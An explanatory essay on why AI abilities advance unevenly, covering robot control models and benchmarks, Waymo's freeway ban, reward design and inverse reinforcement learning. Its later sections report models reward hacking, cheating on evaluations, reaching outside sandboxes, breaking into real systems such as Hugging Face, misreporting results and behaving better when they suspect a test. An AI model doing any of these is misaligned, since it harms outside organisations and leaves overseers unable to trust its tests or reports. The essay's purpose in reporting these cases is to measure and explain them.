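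Separate programs make faults easier to locate, but someone has to write the planner's rules. In *Science and Engineering for Learning Robots* (2021), Eric Jang, then a robotics researcher at Google, used the example of spreading jam on toast. A programmer can divide the job into scooping, depositing and spreading, but the toaster may be unplugged, the jar may be nearly empty, or the last slice of the loaf may be crust side up. Jang thought that writing code for every such case would be hopeless even with perfect perception. He wanted to train a single network to turn camera pixels into movements, so that it would learn the exceptions from data.

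### From camera image to motor command

A vision-language-action model does roughly what Jang proposed. Developers take a vision-language model and train it further on recordings of robots at work, until it produces movements as well as words. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, describe a model of this kind from the company Physical Intelligence. It has about five billion weights and runs in a cycle:

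1. The robot sends up to four camera views, with several frames from the last few seconds, and the positions of its joints.
2. A second network of the same design turns the instruction, for example "clean the kitchen", into a next step such as "open the fridge door".
3. Where it helps, an image generator draws what the cameras should see once the door is open. It draws a new picture when the step changes or four seconds have passed.
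4. The main model combines all this, and a smaller network attached to it, the action expert, produces a chunk of 50 commands.
5. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25 of them and then switches to a newer chunk.

Most of the company's robots execute 50 commands a second, so a chunk covers one second of movement. The model replaces the chunk two or three times a second. The robot keeps moving while the model computes, so the developers simulated delays of up to 0.24 seconds during training to make each new chunk continue smoothly from the old one. The commands are target positions, and a conventional spring-like controller still drives the motors.

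The action expert starts with 50 random commands and improves them in five passes:

*A* ← *A* + *v*(*A*, images, instruction) / 5

Here *A* is the whole chunk and *v* is the correction the network has learned to make. This method can produce one of several good movements instead of their average. Averaging fails when, for example, half the recordings reach around a kettle on the left and half on the right, because the average path runs into the kettle.

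Errors can build up in two ways. Within a chunk, the robot moves for up to half a second using an old picture. Over a whole task, a small slip can put the arm in a position the recordings never covered, where the next command is likely to be worse. Suppose a ten-second movement takes 500 commands and the model goes wrong once in 1,000. If it recovers at once, it issues half a wrong command per movement on average. If it never recovers, every later command is wrong too, and the average is more than 100. Recovering from mistakes therefore matters more than a slightly lower error rate, and developers now include failed attempts in the training data, with the mistakes labelled.

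### Demonstrations and measured trials

A company's video of a robot doing a task shows only that the robot has done it at least once. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), written for Epoch AI, investigated such videos. Robots had turned keys, laced shoes and put earphones into their case, but usually after training on that task in that setting, and typically three to ten times more slowly than a person. The closest example to assembling IKEA furniture was a robot that positioned one type of plank while a person did all the screwing. By contrast, robots that pick items in warehouses succeed more than 99% of the time, according to roboticists interviewed for the paper. Companies can arrange warehouses to suit their robots, but people won't do the same with their homes.

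In the hardest independent test, *RoboDojo*, university researchers (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) set 18 tasks for three types of two-armed robot, with ten attempts at each task. The best of ten models, Physical Intelligence's π0.5, completed 12.8% of its attempts. It stacked bowls in six attempts out of ten, took LEGO apart in one, and failed every attempt to plug in a charger or hang up mugs. Skilled human operators succeeded every time when steering the same arms by remote control, so poor hardware can't explain the models' failures.

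Results depend heavily on who chooses the tasks. In *LM-X* (2026), π0.5 completed 36.4% of attempts at seven other real-robot tasks, and the paper's new model completed 73.5%. All the models were trained on the same number of demonstrations of those tasks. The winning model's developers designed this comparison, so it's better evidence that such models can learn particular tasks than that they are generally reliable.

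Figure, which makes humanoid robots, ran a much larger trial in 30 San Francisco Bay Area homes that its robots had never entered. Its Helix 2.5 model had to tidy a living room, make a bed or fold towels. According to 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026), 237 of 420 attempts (56%) succeeded in a blind evaluation. 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”* explains that tidying meant putting away all 13 to 15 toys, and that any safety intervention by a person counted as a failure.

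Figure calls the result "zero-shot", which usually means without any training on the task. Here only the homes and objects were new, because the model had practised all three chores elsewhere. 极客公园's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026) reports competitors' claim that the model didn't generalise at all, which goes too far, since success in more than half of 30 unfamiliar homes is a useful kind of generalisation. But the trial didn't test any chore the model hadn't practised. The robot was also slow, taking more than five minutes to fold four towels in a demonstration video described in 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026).

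π0.7 offers some evidence of transfer to a new body. It folded a T-shirt with a heavy pair of arms for which its training data contained no laundry folding, and did about as well as expert operators on their first try with those arms. A first try is a fairly low bar, however. Physical Intelligence's customers still adapt its models by uploading recordings from their own robots, according to Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026).

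The amount of training data has grown mainly because companies have added videos of people. Physical Intelligence trained its first model, π0, on roughly 10,000 hours of robot recordings in 2024. In August 2026 Dyna Robotics (2026) announced a model trained on more than a million hours of first-person video. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because a video of a hand doesn't include the motor commands a robot would need.

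### Language models that write robot programs

The two highest-ranked systems in Playground's index are general language models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. Each controls a robot by writing a program, which the robot runs and the model can then revise based on the result. *CaP-X*, by Fu, Yu and colleagues, studies this method systematically. The method brings back part of the old pipeline, but a language model now writes the rules that Jang considered too numerous for a programmer.

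Playground puts the odds that GPT-6.2 Astra outscores π0 on the same benchmark at about 100 to 1. These odds doubled every five months for two years and have doubled about every five weeks since September. But π0 is a weak baseline: it completed only 1.7% of its attempts on RoboDojo's real robots. The share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80% of the time is easier to interpret. On five benchmarks that Playground has followed since January 2025, this share rose from 25% to 43% in three months.

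On the hardest real-robot tasks, each success takes about 30 minutes and $115 in computing, including failed attempts. A single attempt takes around three minutes. Playground calculates that the top system would finish nine in ten of these tasks within a year if the recent pace continued, and about a quarter at the earlier pace. Three months of data are not enough to determine which is more likely.

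### Waymo's record

Driverless cars are the largest example of perception, prediction and control working together without a human driver. A Waymo car uses cameras, radar and laser scanners to locate other road users, predicts where each will go, chooses a path and follows it. Following the path is simpler than controlling a robot that does housework, because a car mainly needs a steering angle and a speed, while a two-armed robot may have to coordinate a dozen joints. The car also has to avoid objects rather than handle them.

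In November 2026 Fortune reported Waymo's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June, which found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Waymo divides the number of crashes by the miles driven and compares the result with a human rate for the same cities, a method its researchers had described in earlier studies. The researchers estimate the human rate from police crash records and traffic counts, then adjust it for where the cars drive and for injury crashes that people don't report to the police.

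Waymo did this analysis itself and has an interest in the outcome, but companies have to report their crashes to federal regulators, so outsiders can check Waymo's crash count. The estimate for human drivers involves more judgement, but it would have to be more than five times too high for Waymo's advantage to disappear. Even 270 million miles are too few to compare death rates precisely, because crashes in America kill only a little over one person per 100 million miles driven.

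The average is also weak evidence about freeway driving. Waymo began carrying the public on freeways without a driver only in November 2025, and Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, reports that the company had offered these rides in just five of its 13 operating areas.

### What failed at the construction zone

On 11 November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Three cars had entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, according to Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026). The department noted that such incidents had continued despite corrective steps Waymo took after similar ones in May. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* describes another incident,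 in which a car tried to pass a police traffic break (patrol cars holding back the traffic behind them). After the ban, Waymo also paused freeway rides in its other markets.

The cars may have failed to detect the cones, detected them without working out that the road was closed, or recognised the closure and driven in anyway. The traffic break gives the best clue, because a car that tries to get round patrol cars has almost certainly detected them. The fault probably lay in understanding what the officers were doing or deciding how to respond.

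The closure is harder to diagnose. Three cars made the same mistake, which suggests a common cause rather than a chance sensor fault, but they all run the same software, so the cause could be in any part of it. The cars' logs could show which part failed. If a log contains the cones but no closed road, the car misunderstood the scene, and if it contains a closed road, the car made a bad choice. Engineers could also replay the drive in simulation with the closure marked by hand and check whether the car still enters.

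### Seeing, planning or practice

*Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), a study for Anthropic, connected general language models to robots in various ways, mostly in simulation. The models were too slow for some uses, since keeping a legged robot upright takes about 83 decisions a second and they managed one every few seconds. The researchers therefore paused the simulation while the models generated their responses. Even so, the best model completed only 5.5% of kitchen tasks, such as putting a plate on a stove, when it had to move the robot's arm itself.

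They then changed one thing at a time:

| Change | Result | Weakness it points to |
|---|---|---|
| A pointer reports which object is at a chosen spot in the picture, and how far away | Claude Mythos Preview improves from 6% to 32% on ten tasks | Judging distance |
| A map replaces the camera, and the model must plan the whole route in advance | With practice, models complete an easy corridor, but 20 practice runs aren't enough for a harder course | Planning |
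| A trained vision-language-action model proposes the arm's movements | Every language model improves greatly | Practice at moving |

The pointer gave the model no help with planning or movement, so its effect is good evidence that poor perception was limiting performance. A picture with the distances shown in colour hardly helped, which suggests that the model needed the information in a more precise form. Recognising objects wasn't the main difficulty. In a trial with a real four-legged robot, Claude Opus 4.6 identified a small bin ahead, wrongly concluded that it was out of the way, and dragged it along for a couple of metres.

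Practice seems to matter more than general reasoning for familiar tasks. The vision-language-action model MolmoAct did better on the standard kitchen tasks alone than with any language model supervising it, because the supervisors overrode good movements. General reasoning did help on three new tasks that MolmoAct never completed alone, where the strongest language models had some successes.

A comparison in Figure's trial also suggests that practice matters. The company trained a second model with the same design and the same recordings of the chores, but without first training it on a large collection of human behaviour. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that this model succeeded in 9% of attempts, compared with 56% for Helix 2.5. The comparison can't show how much of the difference came from learning to move and how much from learning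 to see, because Helix 2.5 started from random weights and had to learn to see from that collection too.

RoboDojo points to both weaknesses. When Chen and colleagues changed the lighting, background and clutter in simulation but kept the tasks the same, the leading model's score fell from 22 to 1.6 out of 100. Clutter also makes reaching harder, but a drop this large suggests that the model had learned what particular scenes look like. On precision tasks, many models failed to line up a key but made the insertion movement anyway. Chen and colleagues attribute many such failures to poor error correction rather than to misunderstanding the task.

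On this evidence, control lags mainly because robots have had too little varied practice, especially at recovering from mistakes, and because they judge distance and position poorly. Planning is more of an obstacle in long or new tasks than in short, familiar chores. Training on robot tasks may also explain why language models now lead Playground's index. GPT-6.2 Astra rates 382 points higher than its coding ability predicts, nearly a tenfold difference in odds. Playground suspects that developers have begun training such models specifically to operate robots, though its public results can't confirm this.

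## Giving a system the right objective

The kitchen robot whose designers set no penalty for spills sees the kettle and correctly predicts the risk, but still reaches straight for the cup. Better perception, planning or motor control would not change its choice. Developers can give a system an objective in four main ways: writing the reward by hand, learning it from people's choices, having a model apply written principles, or checking answers automatically. Language model developers usually combine several of these.

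### Writing the reward by hand

A hand-written reward is a formula that turns events into points. In a board game, the formula is easy to write. AlphaZero received 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, and winning was exactly what its designers wanted. In most other activities, designers have to give points for something that usually goes along with success.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) gives the example of CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. OpenAI trained a system to play it in 2016, using the game's score as the reward. The game awards points for hitting targets along the course, and the targets reappear after a while. The system found a lagoon where the boat could circle and hit the same three targets repeatedly. The boat crashed, caught fire and never finished the race, but the system scored about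 20% more than human players.

Suppose finishing the course takes two minutes and earns 1,000 points, while each circle in the lagoon takes ten seconds and earns 100. After two minutes the circling boat has 1,200 points and is still scoring. A stronger planner would only have found the lagoon sooner. The designers could subtract points for crashes, but then they would have to foresee the next loophole. Jang's objection to writing rules for spreading jam on toast also applies here, because there are too many exceptions to list.

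### Learning the reward from comparisons

People can often recognise a good result without being able to write a formula for it. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated robot to do a backflip by showing people about 900 pairs of short clips and asking which looked more like one. Developers of language models do the same with pairs of answers. A network called a reward model gives each answer a score *r* and learns to predict which one people will choose:

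P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(*r*_A − *r*_B))

The probability is the logistic function of the difference between the scores. A difference of 0 gives 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73% and a difference of 3 gives 95%.

Suppose someone asks whether a mole on their arm is dangerous. Answer A says it is harmless. Answer B says it is probably harmless, lists the warning signs and recommends a doctor if any appear. The reward model gives A a score of 1.5 and B a score of 0.5, so it predicts that people will choose A 73% of the time. The rater chooses B. The error is the negative logarithm of 0.27, the probability the model gave to B, which is about 1.3. Training reduces this error in the same way as an image network's. If the correction acted directly on the scores with a step size of 1, A would fall to 0.77 and B would rise to 1.23. The predicted probability of choosing B would rise from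 27% to 61%.

After many thousands of comparisons, the reward model can score answers that nobody has compared. The language model then writes answers, and reinforcement learning makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model:

total = *r* − β · ln(*p* / *p*₀)

Here *p* is the probability that the language model now gives the answer, *p*₀ is that probability before this stage, and β sets the size of the penalty. If an answer has become 20 times as likely and β is 0.1, the penalty is 0.3. The penalty is needed because the reward model is reliable only for answers similar to those that people compared.

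The formula also loses information about what people want. If 73 raters in 100 choose A because they like short answers and 27 choose B because they like long ones, the reward model learns a score difference of 1. It would learn the same difference if all 100 raters slightly preferred A but chose inconsistently enough to produce the same split. Adding 10 points to every score changes none of the probabilities, so the scores don't indicate whether even the better answer is good enough to give.

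*HARVE* (2026) tested reward models on pairs of answers, one good and one that exploits the models' weaknesses. Eight openly available models scored the good answer higher in 68% to 84% of pairs on average, compared with 50% for guessing. One kind of attack, hedge stripping, removes expressions of doubt, as the flat answer about the mole does. On those pairs, one model scored the good answer higher only 21% of the time. A model with 20 billion weights did worse than several smaller ones in most categories. Companies may have better, unpublished reward models.

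### Written principles and automatic checks

In 2022 Anthropic published a method that replaces many of the human comparisons with a written list of principles. The language model answers a question, criticises its answer using one of the principles, and rewrites it. Developers then train the model on the rewritten answers. Next, a model compares pairs of answers according to the principles, and developers use its choices to train a reward model with the same logistic formula.

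Anyone can read such principles, and the company can change a sentence without collecting thousands of new comparisons. But a model still has to interpret the words, and the judging model may share the blind spots of the model in training. Even a clear principle doesn't guarantee the behaviour it describes. In Claude's constitution, which cheema (2026) quotes in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, Anthropic asks for "Behaving consistently, whether or not you think you're being tested or observed". Recent tests suggest that Anthropic has not fully achieved this.

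The recent gains in planning are based on automatic checks, which need no judge. A program, for example, is rewarded if it passes its tests. But it gets the same reward whether it solves the problem or just contains a list of the expected outputs. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) defines reward hacking as improving the measured objective by exploiting its omissions or quirks instead of improving the intended outcome. The boat in the lagoon, the overconfident medical answer and the program with memorised outputs all fit this definition.

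### How optimisation finds the flaw

A reward can be almost perfect and still give terrible results if a system searches hard enough for a high score. Suppose a language model writes several answers to a question and a reward model selects the one with the highest score. The quality of ordinary answers ranges from 0 to 10, with every value equally likely, and the reward model scores them perfectly. But one answer in 1,000 contains a trick, such as an invented reference, that earns a score of 11 and makes the answer worthless.

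| Answers to choose from | Average score of the selected answer | Its average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 10 | 9.1 | 9.0 |
| 100 | 10.0 | 9.0 |
| 1,000 | 10.6 | 3.7 |
| 10,000 | 11.0 | 0.0 |

Choosing among ten answers is much better than taking the first. With 1,000, there is a 63% chance that at least one contains the trick, and an answer that contains it is always chosen. The score keeps rising as the number of answers grows, so a developer who watches only the score sees nothing wrong. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured a similar rise and fall in answer quality at OpenAI in 2022, using a large reward model in place of the human judges.

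Automatic checks can produce the same pattern. *Countdown-Code* (2026) trained small language models with such checks while separately tracking a true reward. Cheating began when the true reward stopped rising in two models, and as it fell in two others. That timing makes sense, because once a model can no longer gain by solving more problems, cheating is the easiest way to raise its score. The models also cheated on harder programming problems, though less often, perhaps because it was also harder to cheat successfully on them.

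A comparison of two DeepSeek models suggests that the training behind the gains in planning can also encourage cheating. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) gave models tasks that involved using tools and offered opportunities to cheat. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the company's first reasoning model, cheated in 13.9% of cases. *EvalSafetyGap* reports a rate of 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3, the model R1-Zero was built from, but warns against generalising from a single family of models. R1-Zero was also an experiment that skipped most of the further training companies give their products.

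### Why a photograph is easier to label

Whether a photograph shows a fox doesn't depend on what the labeller wants to see. Labellers make mistakes, as Karpathy did with ImageNet's dogs, but somebody can look again or ask a zoologist. ImageNet's designers had to choose the categories, but after that, facts about the animals determined which label was right.

A comparison between two answers records only which one a particular person picked. If raters pick the more flattering answer, a reward model that accurately predicts their choices will reward flattery, and training it on more comparisons of the same kind will make it do so more reliably. Deciding that the raters chose wrongly requires a judgment about what they should have preferred, which the comparisons don't contain.

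Errors of perception are also easier to correct than errors in the objective. A robot that misjudges a distance misses the cup, and its developers can see that it missed. The boat in CoastRunners received no such correction, because its behavior earned a high reward.

### The same behaviour from opposite aims

If people can't write down what they want, a system might work it out by watching them, an approach called inverse reinforcement learning. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that this cannot succeed on behaviour alone, even if the system knows exactly how the world works and what the person would do in every situation.

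They describe a person as a reward function *R*, which contains the person's aims, and a planner *p*, which turns those aims into behaviour. The planner includes all of the person's intelligence, biases and mistakes. The observer knows the behaviour π and looks for a pair that produces it:

*p*(*R*) = π

Observed behaviour alone doesn't reveal a person's reward function, because for every reward function there is some planner that produces the same behaviour. Suppose Ann passes a bakery every morning and buys a cake. She might want the cake, or she might want to avoid it and be bad at planning.

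| What Ann wants | How she chooses | What she does | How to help her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cake | She always picks the best option | Buys a cake | Bring her cake |
| To avoid cake | She always picks the worst option | Buys a cake | Keep cake away from her |
| Nothing in particular | She follows a fixed routine | Buys a cake | Do nothing |
| Good health | She chooses well until she smells baking | Buys a cake | Suggest another route |

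Suppose Ann wants cake, so buying it is worth 1 to her and walking on is worth 0. She picks the option with the higher value and buys the cake. If she instead wants to avoid cake, buying it is worth −1 and walking on is worth 0, but she will still buy it if she perversely picks the option with the lower value. Watching her in restaurants or supermarkets doesn't help distinguish the two cases, because reversing both her aims and her way of choosing leaves her behaviour unchanged everywhere.

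Scientists usually deal with such ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation. Image networks have a milder version of the problem. Countless functions fit any set of training pictures, but preferring simple ones tends to select a function that also works on new pictures. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore asked whether this preference would identify Ann's aims. They measured an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it.

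Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help, because the perverse explanation is the sensible one with two minus signs added, and the two programs are almost equally long. The routine explanation is little more than a description of what Ann does, while the sensible one has to describe her weaknesses in detail. Armstrong and Mindermann mention anchoring, the tendency of irrelevant numbers to influence what people will pay. A full explanation would have to include why the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

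The proof about opposite aims is the firmer part of this argument, since it requires only a programming language that can express operations such as reversal briefly. The claim that the sensible explanation is much more complex than the absurd ones is a conjecture, though psychology supports it, as does the long failure of philosophers and economists to find a simple definition of rationality. The proof alone is enough to rule out simplicity as a guide to what Ann wants. This matters in practice because, whatever an assistant does for her, some reward function that fits her behaviour makes the loss at least half the worst possible loss.

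### What can be added to behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann suggest a solution to the problem they raise. People constantly judge one another's aims and mistakes, and they often agree, so they must share assumptions about what people want and what counts as reasonable. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. A designer could build a few of them into a system and have it learn the rest from data. For example, the designer might assume that a choice people regret after thinking it over was probably a mistake.

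Reward models already contain such an assumption. The logistic formula assumes that people usually choose the better option and that their mistakes are random. That rules out the perverse Ann, but it also means that the model treats any consistent mistake as a preference. If confident answers fool most raters, the model will score confident answers higher.

In 2019, Rohin Shah and colleagues tested whether a system could learn people's typical mistakes instead of assuming them. In small simulated worlds, they trained a network to imitate how a person plans while also learning the reward. Learning the biases worked better than assuming the wrong ones, but the network planned less exactly than a conventional algorithm, and the resulting loss outweighed the gain from learning the biases.

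Asking Ann what she wants doesn't avoid the problem either, because her answer is also behaviour, and a perfectly perverse Ann who hated cake would insist that she loves it. Believing her requires assuming that people mostly tell the truth about their wishes, which is reasonable. Language models have also been trained on so many human judgments about wishes, excuses and regrets that they can predict fairly well what people would say about Ann. The proof doesn't rule this out, but developers still have to decide whose judgments to treat as the standard, because no amount of data can settle that choice.

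### Finding a goal, knowing values and acting on them

Discussions of whether AI systems understand their objectives often treat several abilities as one. Suppose a company asks a coding agent to make a broken program pass its tests. The agent can work out that the immediate goal is for every test to pass without knowing that the company wants working software and would object if the agent deleted the tests. An agent that does know this can still delete them. It can also repair the program properly only when somebody is watching, and delete the tests otherwise.

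ARC-AGI-3 measures only the ability to infer a goal, so GPT-6.2 Astra's perfect score is little evidence about the model's own aims. Language models have also learned a good deal about what people value. Danica Dillion and colleagues reported in 2025 that people rated GPT-4o's advice on ethical dilemmas slightly more moral and trustworthy than the *New York Times* ethics columnist's. These ratings measure approval of written advice, and a model can write advice that people approve of without following it.

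*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, a study by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), provides evidence about whether models act on such knowledge. AISI counted a model as cheating if it took an action that was outside the scope of its task or broke the rules. In some cases, the model considered in its chain of thought whether an action would be cheating, then took it anyway. Better knowledge of the rules would not have prevented those cases. In other cases, the model may have misunderstood what the rules allowed. When AISI asked models about their behaviour afterwards, they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time and often called it permitted.

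Researchers have the most trouble measuring whether a model behaves the same way when unobserved, because a test is a form of observation. They can only vary how likely the model is to identify a situation as a test.

### How often models cheat

Every model in AISI's study tried to cheat on some of the cybersecurity tasks, which ask a model to find a hidden string of characters by breaking into a simulated system. Models searched the internet for solutions, attacked computers that were not the target, and probed the testing software for the answer. When an error made one task impossible to solve, the model working on it wrote a program and ran it on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own systems. Cheating may have been more common than AISI reported, because the model it used to detect cheating may have missed some cases.

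*Reward Hacking Benchmark* reports much lower rates. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from 2025, never cheated, and GPT-4o cheated in 0.9% of cases. Claude Opus 4.5 also completed 88.5% of its tasks, which matters because a model that attempted nothing would never cheat either.

The two studies don't contradict each other, since the opportunities and incentives to cheat differed. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) planted four kinds of loophole in 21 text games and found that a model's rate of cheating in one setting did not predict its rate in another. Even among loopholes of the same kind, some were much easier to find and exploit than others. *EvalSafetyGap* recommends that researchers report whether a model could see the tests or the scoring code, how many times they ran the model, how they defined cheating, and whether the model still cheated after they closed the loophole.

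Models have also caused harm outside their tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a hacking exercise in which AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR concluded that the agents were apparently trying mainly to find out how their evaluation was scored.

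Such incidents seem to be rare among all model activity. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. A search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as severe. That is about one in 120 million, but neither this figure nor the nine in 43 from AISI's exercise is a general rate of misbehaviour. Most of the transcripts offered no opportunity for a break-in, while AISI asked the models to hack and ran its exercise without the usual safeguards.

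The objective was only part of the problem in the four cases. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error made this false. A model that attacks a real computer because it believes the computer is simulated is mistaken about the world, whatever its aims.

### Anthropic's sandbox test

Developers often run agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the files, tools and networks an agent can reach. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes how Anthropic tests whether its models respect those limits. Siren gives a model a routine task in a deliberately weakened sandbox and places something outside the sandbox that would help the model finish.

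*Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5 and 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5. O'Rahilly and Kaviani report that recent Claude models reach outside in a fifth to a third of cases, so the 3.1% is probably the rate of misusing what lies outside, a more serious step, and not the rate of reaching outside at all.

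With simple measures, the models reached outside the sandbox up to 96% less often. For example, Anthropic described the sandbox and its rules to the model and gave it a way to report weaknesses. The effect of the description suggests that some of the models had not realised where the boundary was. For a company that uses such an agent, writing clear rules is much more practical than waiting for a model with a better objective.

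The table compares some of these results and shows how much they depend on the test. It includes a benchmark of tempting shortcuts that peralice (2026) describes in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*.

| Test | Model | Share of cases with the unwanted behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| *Reward Hacking Benchmark* | Claude Opus 4.5 | 0% |
| *Reward Hacking Benchmark* | DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% |
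| Shortcuts (peralice) | Claude Opus 5.5 | about 30% |
| Shortcuts (peralice) | Claude Fable 5.2 | about 10% |
| Weakened sandbox (Pogorelec) | Claude Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Weakened sandbox (Pogorelec) | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Weakened sandbox (Pogorelec) | Claude Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

Claude Opus 5.5 has a rate of about 30% on one test and 3.3% on another. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 also have different rates, although Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that they are one underlying model with different safeguards. Only comparisons within a test are evidence of improvement.

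### Models that suspect a test

Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in November 2026. On peralice's benchmark, the model cheated in hardly any of the set-ups, but it sometimes misreported the numbers in its own solutions. At first, peralice mistook the grader's warnings for errors.

In one set-up where Fable 5.2 cheated, peralice added a line to the prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The model's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while that of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. This was a quick experiment with a single set-up, and peralice calls the results very tentative. The large drop still suggests that Fable 5.2 can avoid the shortcut but often doesn't unless the prompt indicates that its behaviour is being tested.

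Models can also infer that they may be in a test without being told. Anthropic uses tools that examine a model's internal activity, and a second model assesses from the results whether awareness of a test influenced a choice. According to cheema, the second model found this influence in 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. In a separate study from December 2026, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, AISI found that an early version of Mythos 5.2 considered the possibility of an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Much of the difference between 43% and 96% may be because a model can consider that possibility without acting on it.

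cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic published how often awareness shaped a choice, but hardly anything about how it changed the model's behaviour. The size of the effect matters a great deal. If a model suspects a share *s* of its tests, the measured rate of cheating is

measured rate = *s* · (rate when suspicious) + (1 − *s*) · (rate when not suspicious)

Suppose a model cheats in 7% of cases when it suspects a test and in 34% when it doesn't, and that it suspects 43% of its tests. Its measured cheating rate would be about 22%. If an older model cheated 34% of the time and never suspected a test, the new one would seem to cheat about a third less, even though both would cheat equally often in ordinary work.

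For suspicion alone to explain the fall from 39% to 3.1% in the sandbox test, the model would have to suspect at least 92% of the scenarios, even if it never misbehaved when suspicious. AISI's 96% figure shows that such a share is possible. But Opus 5.5 did almost as well as Mythos 5.2 in the sandbox, even though awareness shaped its choices less often in the audits, so at least part of the improvement is probably real.

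### Which yardstick to use

Anthropic has made clear progress within a few months, measured by how often successive models misbehave on the same test. Fable 5.2 cheated less than Fable 5.1 both with and without the added line about a benchmark, so users are better off with the newer model either way.

The results are less favourable for the difference between the two conditions, which grew from 4 points in Fable 5.1 to 27 in Fable 5.2. A good test score is therefore weaker evidence of how the newer model behaves at work. This matters more to a company deciding whether its next model is safe to release than to somebody who wants a program repaired today.

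Neither measure resembles those for perception and planning. The human score on Humanity's Sixth Sense shows roughly how much the models still have to improve. A cheating rate of 0% would show only that a model avoided the kinds of misconduct its testers had thought of. The model could still pursue a badly chosen goal by permitted means, as happened when models designed useless evaluations for METR.

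Progress on objectives also doesn't seem to come automatically with more capable models. AISI found no clear relation between capability and cheating, and concluded that the details of each developer's training matter more. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists the possibility that the company's models recognise tests more often than it believes. The incidents in cybersecurity tests also made Anthropic less certain, and it raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", a change the report discusses. The rating for Mythos 5.2 in November was still "low", despite the 3.1% in the sandbox.

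## Why the parts advance at different speeds

Language models' scores on unfamiliar games rose from 0.5% to 100% in eight months, while robots still fail to plug in a charger and nobody has a good measure of a model's objectives. Researchers have suggested five main reasons for such differences: how many labelled examples exist, how many sequential steps a task needs, whether a program can check the answers, how much data exists in general, and how long ago the human ability evolved. Each reason implies a different order of progress, so we can compare them with what happened.

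### Labelled examples and quick corrections

In *Unsupervised learning, attention, and other mysteries* (Beyer, 2015), Ilya Sutskever, who helped build the network that won ImageNet in 2012, explains why supervised learning works. With enough examples, a network's error on its training data is close to its error on new data, so reducing one reduces the other. The main question is whether some setting of the weights gives a good solution. If one does, engineers only need to collect the data and train the network.

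Andrew Ng estimated in a 2016 article from Harvard Business School Publishing that a program that tags photographs needed tens to hundreds of thousands of labelled pictures, and a speech recogniser needed tens of thousands of hours of transcribed audio. Such labels carry far more information than rewards, as LeCun had estimated. Each ImageNet label conveys up to about 10 bits, whereas the result of a game of Go conveys at most one bit after some 200 moves and doesn't identify the losing move.

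If the availability of labels determines how fast each part advances, recognition and translation should come first, games and planning later, and robotics and objectives last. That was roughly the order up to 2017. AlphaZero is only a partial exception, because its search produced a training target for every move, which worked much like a label.

The number of labels can't fully explain why some abilities advanced faster than others. Reasoning models improved quickly at mathematics with rewards for final answers, although nobody labelled the steps in between. Ordinary text does provide many labels, since each next word is the right answer to a prediction, but the same text made language models good translators years before it made them reliable planners.

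### Recognition in a hundred steps

A neuron needs a few thousandths of a second to respond to its inputs, but people can name a picture, or decide whether a sound is an English noun, in about half a second. Feldman, Fanty and colleagues (1987), in *Computing with Structured Connectionist Networks*, concluded that the brain does such tasks in about a hundred steps, one after another. The best AI programs of the time needed millions. The brain needs so few because about 100 billion neurons work at once.

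Sutskever told Beyer that an old argument had motivated the ImageNet work: if people recognise things in a few massively parallel steps, a large network of 10 or 15 layers should be able to do so too. Each layer is one step, and graphics chips could do the many calculations within a layer at the same time.

Ng's one-second rule is a practical version of the same idea. He repeated it to Fortune (2017). His examples of tasks AI could take over included spotting suspicious behaviour in security video and deciding whether a car is about to hit a pedestrian.

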